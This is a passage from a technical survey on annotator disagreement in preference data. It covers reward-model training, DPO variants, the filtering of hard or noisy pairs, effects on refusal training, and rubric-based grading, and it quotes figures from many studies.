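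Annotators' preferences diverged in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In the test sets, annotators had strong preferences on both sides in about 15% of MultiPref pairs and 12% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

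| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
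| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and people reasonably differ over which is more useful. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In one response the model described itself as a robust database, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

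*Diverging Preferences* concludes that individual tastes cause most of the disagreement, and annotators' mistakes much less of it. It is plausible that tastes cause most of it, but the table can't establish that annotators' mistakes cause much less. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, which can't show whether an annotator clicked the wrong button. Even the "errors" row covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others may have forgiven. When three of the researchers independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

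### Reward gaps on agreed and divided pairs

The researchers then trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either the majority labels or every vote. The table shows the average probability that the formula gives to whichever response each model scored higher, so 50% would mean equal scores.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
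|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging preferences | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, strong on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about pairs that divided annotators as about pairs they agreed on. It was most confident when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every vote lowered the model's confidence, as the six-to-four calculation predicts, but it did so almost as much for pairs annotators agreed on as for pairs that divided them.

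The calculation assumes that the model can set a separate gap for every pair, but on a new pair it has only the text. If it can't predict from the text which pairs will divide people, its best prediction is the average vote share for similar pairs, which makes it less confident about all of them. This is probably why adding the votes helped so little. In the strongly contested pairs, the differences that provoke strong feelings, such as answer length, may also be the ones that affect the scores most.

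A single score also cannot distinguish a divided vote from a close call. A gap near zero between the scores of A and B might mean that everyone finds the responses about equally good, or that half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. In the table, ties have the smallest gaps. Using a small gap to identify diverging preferences worked slightly worse than guessing.

### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

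*Diverging Preferences* therefore gives each response a distribution of rewards. The model predicts the mean, which represents how good people find the response on average, and the standard deviation, which represents how much their opinions differ. Subtracting response B's reward from response A's also gives a distribution, which fixed cutoffs divide into the answers annotators can give. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a strong preference for A. Differences below −0.5 work the same way for B.

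Suppose A's mean is 0.4 higher than B's. The predicted answers depend heavily on the standard deviation of the difference:

| Standard deviation | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 41% | 54% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 19% | 19% | 16% | 17% |

Training adjusts the means and spreads so that these predictions match the annotators' answers as closely as possible. To find divisive pairs, the researchers looked for responses with close means and large spreads. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5, and treated a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 were likely.

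They measured detection by AUC, here the chance that a method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| One score, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
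| Probability of each rating | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best of the new models improved AUC by about 0.16 over the Bradley-Terry models. The model with a mean and a spread did this without losing accuracy. But an AUC of 0.65 still means ranking the two pairs wrongly more than a third of the time, so these models can flag pairs for a closer look but can't replace repeated annotation. Similarly, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that when models predicted how much people's ratings of an item vary, the predictions clustered near the middle of the range and underestimated disagreement on the most disputed items.

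The spread is also hard to learn from votes alone. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider models that predict the vote from

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where r is the mean, s is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 with a combined spread of 4 gives 60%, and so does a lead of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1. Multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the votes can't determine the scale. (The cutoffs between slight and strong preferences in *Diverging Preferences* do fix a scale, but many datasets record only which response won.)

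Fang and colleagues solve this by adding a rough quality label (bad, normal or good) to individual responses. The label records whether a response clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low bar and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. They prove that two bars are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of every response.

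They trained small Llama models on four datasets with divided votes. With three-billion-parameter models and MultiPref as the training data, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, 73.2% for a model with a spread but no quality labels, and 78.4% to 82.1% for versions with both. On a benchmark of human preferences, however, one version with quality labels scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

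The quality labels came from other models, either an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model acting as judge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those models' existing ability to judge responses. Each response also received only one label, so the experiment doesn't show that the learned spreads match how much people disagree.

Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to choose the best of several responses and to train a language model. A larger reward model, standing in for human judgment, scored their method highest in both tests. Selection improved when they subtracted some of the spread from each response's mean score. This makes a system more cautious, but it also lowers the score of any response that divides people, including an unusual poem that many readers would love.

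A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't represent the ratings of a response that half of annotators rate 1 and half rate 5. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit with a method borrowed from image generation. The model starts from random noise and refines it over ten steps into a set of scores for a response. Repeating this 32 times with new noise gives 32 sets of scores, which can form several clusters.

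In a comparison with HelpSteer2's individual ratings, the model's helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within a point of one another, and for 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Clusters were more common where annotators disagreed, but they also often appeared where annotators nearly agreed, so they are weak evidence that annotators were divided on any particular response. The practical gains were mixed. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, setting aside the 30% of pairs on which the model was least certain raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. But when the model had to choose a response every time, penalising the spread of its scores improved results by less than half a percentage point.

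Predicting a distribution does not help much if the training labels contain no disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is

P(chosen beats rejected) = Σₛ p(chosen scores s) × p(rejected scores below s)

With the same 32-billion-parameter language model, training this way beat the Bradley-Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across several benchmarks. The researchers expect such a model to be able to represent annotators' disagreements, but they trained it on pairs with a single recorded winner, and the formula rewards moving the winner's probability towards 9 and the loser's towards 1. A six-to-four pair recorded as a win for A therefore pushes the model towards certainty, as it would a Bradley-Terry model. The trained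 model's spread may reflect how hard the winner was to predict rather than how much people disagree.

### How automated judges treat refusals and clarifying questions

Developers can also pick a side when they evaluate a finished model. *Diverging Preferences* tested a language model as a judge and found that it named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for agreed ones (64.6%), but not for diverging pairs with strong preferences on both sides (65.0%).

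When people were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it preferred refusals that suggested a solution or professional help over simple statements that the model couldn't comply.

The researchers also had a judge score responses to underspecified requests. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. These scores don't measure what users would prefer, since answering a question takes them an extra turn, but a developer who relied on the scores would have a reason to train the model not to ask.

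To see whether this affects a real benchmark, the researchers used their distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied. On another six, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different response in five of those cases.

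They recommend removing such prompts from benchmarks that use automated judges. This would stop the benchmarks from penalising a developer whose policy is to refuse whenever any user would want a refusal, but a separate test would then have to check whether the model follows that policy.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

An annotator who votes for A over B may still find B acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. A person could accept either year, depending on how they read the question.

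Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, written by different language models, and three participants judged them. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason, and they could accept all three or none.

On 85 of the prompts (79%), more than one response had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted it. Keeping only one winner for each of these prompts would therefore drop an answer that most participants had accepted. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted a response that explained the tension between national identity and office norms.

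Recording one winner also exaggerated the differences between responses. The response in position A won on 57 prompts and the one in position C on 14, yet A had majority support on 79 prompts and C on 73. Some of that contrast may come from how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had no single most accepted response.

The 79% figure mainly shows that people accept most responses when nothing forces them to choose, so it is weaker evidence about Malaysian perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they held considered views, although the published examples are only illustrations.

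The study is also small, and Chua and colleagues do not present it as a survey of the country. They trained no reward model, so they did not test what happens when a model learns from only the winning answers. Because they removed the forced choice, their data can't show which answer the same people would have picked, since someone can find two answers acceptable and still have a clear favourite.

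### Preferences that may not be worth keeping

A six-to-four vote for A could come from six people who always prefer A and four who always prefer B, or from ten people who each choose A 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model is trained toward the same reward gap between A and B, 0.41, in both cases. But a developer could satisfy the first group by giving different users different answers, which wouldn't help with the second group because its members have no lasting differences in preference.

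Wavering of this kind could account for a lot of disagreement. By the earlier estimate, the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* picked their usual favourite only about 80% of the time. If four annotators had identical tastes but wavered that much, they would all choose the same response in only 41% of pairs. They would split on the other 59%, which is more than the 39% of MultiPref pairs that diverge. The comparison is loose, because the two projects used different tasks and MultiPref's figure excludes pairs with only slight preferences, but a single round of votes can't rule out wavering as the explanation.

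Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine or preserve them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They would exclude or give less weight to answers that don't reflect an opinion, redesign questions that produce unstable answers, and keep the disagreement that remains. They accept that many judgments are sound, especially when one response is clearly better.

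In one of their tests, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a 100-point scale. The prompts included three pairs in which both versions meant the same thing but were worded differently. About 17% of the time, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a reworded version.

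In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if their choice was swapped. Fifty annotators picked the better of two responses and then explained their choices. In four trials per annotator, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Annotators failed to object in 91% of these trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but not that their original choice was arbitrary. The page showed only one response, so annotators had to remember the other, and 40% of annotators showed some awareness of the swaps.

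Wu also reversed labels in the training data of two reward models. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy check could easily miss the errors. In the smaller model, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest reward gaps changed the preferred response in 40% of comparisons, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps changed it in 23%. People are also most likely to waver on close pairs, so unstable answers may do more damage than one would expect from their number.

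Removing unstable annotators also has risks. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent people in the harm study, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering shifted the dataset toward stricter judgements. Part of this gap could be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They suggest repeating a small set of items for each annotator, which would at least show how much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from people who change their ratings when they see the same item again.

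## Whether to drop difficult preference pairs

People waver most when two responses are close in quality, and developers often leave such pairs out of the training data. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers generated four responses to each prompt, had a judge model score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. For safety data, the two scores also had to differ by at least one point on a five-point scale.

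Most research on whether this helps uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### How DPO works

Training on a reward model's scores multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), before rescaling, and DPO applies this relationship in reverse. It takes β times the logarithm of how much a response's probability has grown as that response's reward, and puts the difference between two rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. If annotators preferred response A to response B, the margin m and the loss L are

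m = β ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B) / π₀(B))

L = −ln σ(m)

where π is a response's probability under the model in training and π₀ is its probability under the starting model.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the starting model writes A and B 10% of the time each, and after training it writes A 5% of the time and B 0.5%. With β at 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.23 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But the model now writes something else 94.5% of the time, up from 80%, and the loss doesn't control what that is. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the loss is as low as possible even though the model gives 90% of its probability to a response that appears in no pair.

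### Why similar responses cause trouble

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability, and show that it tends to be worse when the two responses are similar. To see why, suppose a toy model represents each word by one number for how affirmative it is, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. A word's score is this number multiplied by another that represents the prompt. To raise the score of the preferred response, "No", relative to "Never", training has to increase the prompt's number. If that number rises by 1, "Never" loses three points and "No" loses two, but "Yes" gains two.

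The same thing can happen in real models, which use thousands of numbers per word. Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt at a time. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

For longer responses, the researchers used the model's internal representations to measure how similar the two responses in each pair were. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 61,000 pairs scored by language models. Preferred responses lost the most probability in the group where the paired responses were most similar, and gained probability in the group where they were least similar. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes. The loss of probability from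 preferred responses, called displacement, is often harmless, because the probability may go to responses that are just as good.

### Training on the easier half

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that training a model on preference pairs that are too difficult for it makes it worse. To check whether difficulty is stable, they first recorded, for 300 test pairs, the training step after which a model's margin stayed above 0.4. They repeated this ten times for each of four models with two to nine billion parameters, using different training data each time. The models learned the pairs in much the same order.

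Recording these steps for a whole dataset takes too much computation, so the researchers used validation loss instead. They split the data in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and calculated its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this for three splits and averaged each pair's three losses. Ranking the pairs by average loss closely matched the order in which models learned them, with correlations of about 0.93.

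Selective DPO trains only on the pairs with the lowest validation loss, starting with the easiest. On UltraFeedback, it kept half of the pairs. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 requests with responses GPT-4-Turbo wrote. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long responses.

| Model | Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
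|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | All | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Dropping the harder half raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by about 16 points for Mistral and 10 for Llama. Controlling for length reduced these gains to 12 and 7 points, and the researchers acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They also chose the 50% cutoff after earlier runs on the same 805 requests, which may have inflated the gains. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since training on the easy ones in random order worked about as well.

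The hard pairs reduced the benefit of training, but both models still did better than before DPO, when they won only 6.2% and 4.6% of comparisons. Similarly, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that pairs with a small gap between their reward scores worked poorly, but that no choice of pairs made a model worse than it was before training.

The exact cutoff may not matter much. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested minimum score gaps from one to five points with a related training method. The strictest cutoff left 1,815 pairs and the loosest left 148,764, yet the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The experiment had no run without a filter, so it can't show whether filtering helped.

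### Whether the hard pairs are mislabelled

Gao and colleagues conclude that wrong labels, where the wrong response is marked as preferred, are not the main cause of these results. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, using Mistral-7B and a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k, and performance still dropped when the model reached those pairs. Changing the learning rate and mixing random pairs into each batch did not prevent the drop either.

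The reversal test can detect only whether more than half the labels are wrong, because only then does reversing them all reduce the number of errors. If 30% of the labels were wrong, reversal would make 70% wrong. Reversal also can't help with pairs that divide people evenly, since neither direction is right. The test therefore rules out a set of pairs that is mostly backwards, but the set could still contain many errors or many disputed pairs.

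The researchers also tried correcting only the labels that a reward model contradicted, which raised the win rate by about half a point. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports more encouraging results from this kind of check, with consistent improvements from filtering on reward scores and prompt quality. It found that reward scores contradicted the recorded preference in 20% to 30% of pairs in popular datasets. However, a contradiction doesn't establish whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

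### Larger models can use more of the data

If hard pairs exceed a model's abilities, a larger model should benefit from more of them. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, going from the easiest pairs to the hardest. They estimated that performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3B model and 81% for the 14B model.

A filter tuned on a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger one could learn from. The researchers found some evidence of this when they trained a 7B model on pairs ordered by difficulty for a 3B model. The 7B model improved, but slightly less than with an ordering based on the 7B model itself. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the same point more generally, criticising earlier methods for treating quality as a property of the data alone.

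If every doubling in size kept adding the same amount, the best share would reach 100% at roughly 80 billion parameters. This is a very rough extrapolation from one model family and 7,000 pairs, and the trend may not continue. A larger model also can't make people agree about a pair, though it might learn to predict more accurately which response the dataset's scorer will prefer.

### Imitating the preferred response

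A close pair may contain two excellent responses, and dropping it removes both. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that filters should select clear preferences and also keep high-quality responses well represented, because DPO cannot directly encourage good responses that are missing from its data.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, propose keeping close pairs but using them differently. Their method, MixDPO, measures difficulty by the gap between the scores that language models gave the two responses. If the gap is at least 0.5, it uses the DPO loss. If the gap is smaller, it ignores the rejected response and trains the model to imitate the preferred one:

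L = −(1/T) Σ ln π(word t of A, given the prompt and the earlier words)

where T is the length of A. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) This loss falls only when A becomes more likely, so it avoids likelihood displacement on that pair. On UltraFeedback, the cutoff selected 7,387 pairs for imitation. The researchers first trained on the other pairs with DPO, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then on the close ones.

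They compared MixDPO with ordinary DPO and Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 4.7% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 5.5% | 3.9% | 10.2% |
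| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 6.7% | 7.7% | 10.2% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 with both models, but on Arena-Hard with Llama it did worse than both alternatives. Selective DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO disappeared when win rates were controlled for length. This casts some doubt on Gao and colleagues' gains, although the two teams used different judges. But with a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, Selective DPO won only 1.1% of comparisons, against 20.3% for DPO. That looks more like a failed run than a fair test of filtering.

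A cleaner comparison is between the full MixDPO and a version that stops after the DPO stage, and so drops the close pairs instead of imitating them. Adding the imitation stage noticeably improved the length-controlled win rate but slightly lowered the ordinary win rate.

The method is also sensitive to which pairs it imitates. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO, and a cutoff of 1.5 lowered it to 3.8%. When the researchers swapped the closest 10% of pairs with the next closest 10% to simulate errors in the scores, the win rate fell to 8.7%. Imitating every preferred response, with no DPO at all, gave 0.3%. Close pairs can be useful, but these results don't support replacing DPO with imitation in general.

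Imitation also loses the disagreement between annotators. If six annotators prefer A and four prefer B, MixDPO trains the model to write A and discards B, although it no longer directly lowers B's probability.

### Treating a pair as correct, reversed or tied

In *PLC-DPO* (2026), Cho, Ahn and Yun let the model itself decide how far to trust each label. Their method compares a pair's margin with the average margin in recent training, and expresses the difference in standard deviations as z. It then gives the pair three weights:

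correct: w₁ ∝ p₁ × e^(z/a)

reversed: w₂ ∝ p₂ × e^(−z/a)

tied: w₃ ∝ p₃ × e^(−|z|/b)

The researchers set p₁, p₂, p₃, a and b, and the weights add up to 1. If all five settings were 1, a pair with z = 2 would count as 96% correct and one with z = −2 as 96% reversed. At z = 0, each weight would be a third. The loss is

L = w₁ × (−ln σ(m)) + w₂ × (−ln σ(−m)) + w₃ × ln(1 + e^|m|)

The first term widens the margin in the direction of the recorded preference, the second widens it in the opposite direction, and the third shrinks it towards zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO and then blends in this loss, mostly for pairs where one weight dominates. Pairs with nearly equal weights still get mostly ordinary DPO training.

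Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. The next best method, rDPO, won 55.5%. ROPO, the main baseline that uses filtering, combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering. It averaged 46.7%, but reached 59.6% on UltraFeedback, close to PLC-DPO's 60.7%. Cho and colleagues did not test Selective DPO, so their results don't show whether correcting labels works better than simply dropping hard pairs.

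PLC-DPO helps most when the labels are bad. On two relatively clean datasets, it was about level with DPO (win rates of 50.6% and 50.2%). When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, it won about 70% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on the same corrupted data, and ROPO won nearly as many.

Reversing labels mattered much more than recognising ties. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average win rate was 59.0% for the full PLC-DPO method, 57.6% without tie recognition and 51.6% without label reversal. Gao and colleagues' reversal test failed, but they reversed every hard pair, while PLC-DPO reverses only those whose labels the model contradicts.

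The choice of judge may have inflated PLC-DPO's results, though. Most of the win rates come from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO tends to reverse pairs whose labels conflict with that same model's scores. Reversing them brings the training data closer to those scores. As a check, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge a smaller sample. PLC-DPO still beat DPO, winning 56.8% of comparisons on 200 AlpacaEval 2 requests, but ROPO did almost as well, at 56.5%.

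### Other losses for unreliable labels

A simpler approach is label smoothing, which assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong:

L = −(1 − ε) ln σ(m) − ε ln σ(−m)

Setting ε to 0.4 trains the model as if annotators had split six to four on every pair, including pairs on which they all agreed. Gao and colleagues tried this value and found almost no improvement over DPO.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead estimate how reliable each annotator is. If the model gives probability p to the recorded preference and the annotator is right with probability η, the probability that the label is correct is

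w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

For example, if p is 0.3, a label is probably correct when its annotator is right 90% of the time (w = 0.79), but probably wrong when its annotator is right 60% of the time (w = 0.39). Training weights the recorded preference by w and its reverse by 1 − w, then updates each annotator's estimated accuracy, η, to the average w of their labels.

RE-PO is the Dawid-Skene method with a language model added, and it too can wrongly treat annotators with a consistent minority taste as unreliable. Cao and colleagues report that it raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to seven points, but in Cho and colleagues' 57 comparisons it did no better than DPO (49.2%).

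*SP^2DPO* (2026) uses a language model to judge each pair and weakens training on pairs whose difference is minor or ambiguous. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) adjusts the target margin in the loss for each pair. Both keep close pairs in the data, but neither records how people voted on them.

### A small score gap is not human disagreement

These studies define difficulty by a model's loss, by how similarly a model represents the two responses, or by a small gap between the responses' scores, which usually came from models. None of these measures how much people disagree. A language model may give two responses nearly equal scores even though everyone prefers the first, or give widely different scores to two responses that people are evenly split on.

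People can also disagree about pairs whose responses are dissimilar. In some of these pairs, one response complies with a request and the other refuses. Razin and colleagues found that such pairs tend to have low similarity, so a filter that removes pairs with similar responses would usually keep them.

Cho and colleagues offer a rare comparison of PLC-DPO's tie weights with human votes. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 0.090 for diverging pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The order is sensible, but the differences are tiny, and the tie weight is small even for pairs that divided annotators. *RA-DPO* (2026) does use human agreement to rank its training pairs, but for detecting sexism rather than training a general assistant.

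*Diverging Preferences* found that automated judges, which AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard rely on, can favour compliance over refusal and direct answers over clarifying questions. A model could therefore gain 16 points on AlpacaEval 2 and become worse at recognising ambiguous requests without the decline showing in its score.

### What happens on unsafe prompts

A few studies do test sensitive prompts. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they generated two responses and labeled a refusal as preferred over a response that complied. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and they used a reward model to choose between them.

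DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

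This is strong evidence for dropping similar pairs when a developer wants a model to refuse. The same filter did not help with general requests in Pang and colleagues' tests, where dropping the most similar 10% of UltraFeedback pairs lowered Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.8% to 13.9%. Filtering also helped with safety in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), where DPO on 5,406 contrasting pairs outperformed DPO on the larger set they came from.

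Pang and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues as evidence that removing difficult pairs can harm DPO on tasks involving trustworthiness. But Xu and colleagues did not select pairs by difficulty. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each response as safe or unsafe, and removed pairs in which both responses had the same label. When both responses were safe, the more helpful one counted as preferred. Otherwise the safer one did. Automated evaluators then scored a Llama-2-7B model trained on the remaining pairs:

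| Training pairs | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Removing pairs of unsafe responses improved both the safety and helpfulness scores. Removing pairs of safe responses made the model even safer but much less helpful, because only those pairs had labels recording which response was more helpful. The remaining labels reflected only safety. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a safety filter that keeps a pair only if the two responses differ clearly in risk. This filter would remove many of the same pairs, so a developer who used it would need other data to teach helpfulness.

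## Rubrics, automated graders and the examples they exclude

Developers often write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must do, instead of only asking people which answer they prefer. People or a model then use the rubric to score each response. Developers can then treat any label that conflicts with the rubric as an error, even if the annotator would stand by it.

### Guidelines that impose one view

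In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much prescriptive guidelines change agreement between annotators. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same judgment with only a short definition.

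| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition disagreed about as much as those giving personal views, and on much the same posts, so they probably relied on their own views too. Annotators given detailed guidelines agreed far more. The figures imply that the less common label received about 17% of the votes in that group and about 20% in the others. The guidelines therefore seem to have barely changed how often annotators used each label, but made them much more likely to use it for the same posts.

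The experiment shows that people can apply someone else's definition consistently, whether or not they agree with it. Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that someone misapplied a rule or that the rules are unclear, and both problems can be fixed. Under descriptive guidelines, the disagreement may be what the researchers want to measure. Röttger and colleagues recommend prescriptive guidelines for a company that enforces a content policy and descriptive ones for a study of opinion. They object to datasets built without choosing either approach, whose labels are neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a policy.

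*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each item, because most projects lose this information. Researchers could then see whether two annotators applied different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently.

### When two criteria conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* distinguishes three cases when someone judges a pair of responses by several principles. The principles may all favour the same response, at least two may conflict, or none may favour either response. The researchers took 21 principles from another project and had GPT-4o judge which response each principle favoured in pairs from two safety datasets. Principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs.

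In one of the paper's examples, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful response, but "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. Suppose a user with a headache asks what to do, and the rubric has one criterion for practical help and one for referral. A common way to score a response is

score = (total weight of the criteria it meets) / (total weight of all criteria)

With equal weights, both responses score 0.5. The developers now have three options:

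- **Drop the pair.** The model learns nothing from it, and other training data determines how the model answers people with headaches.
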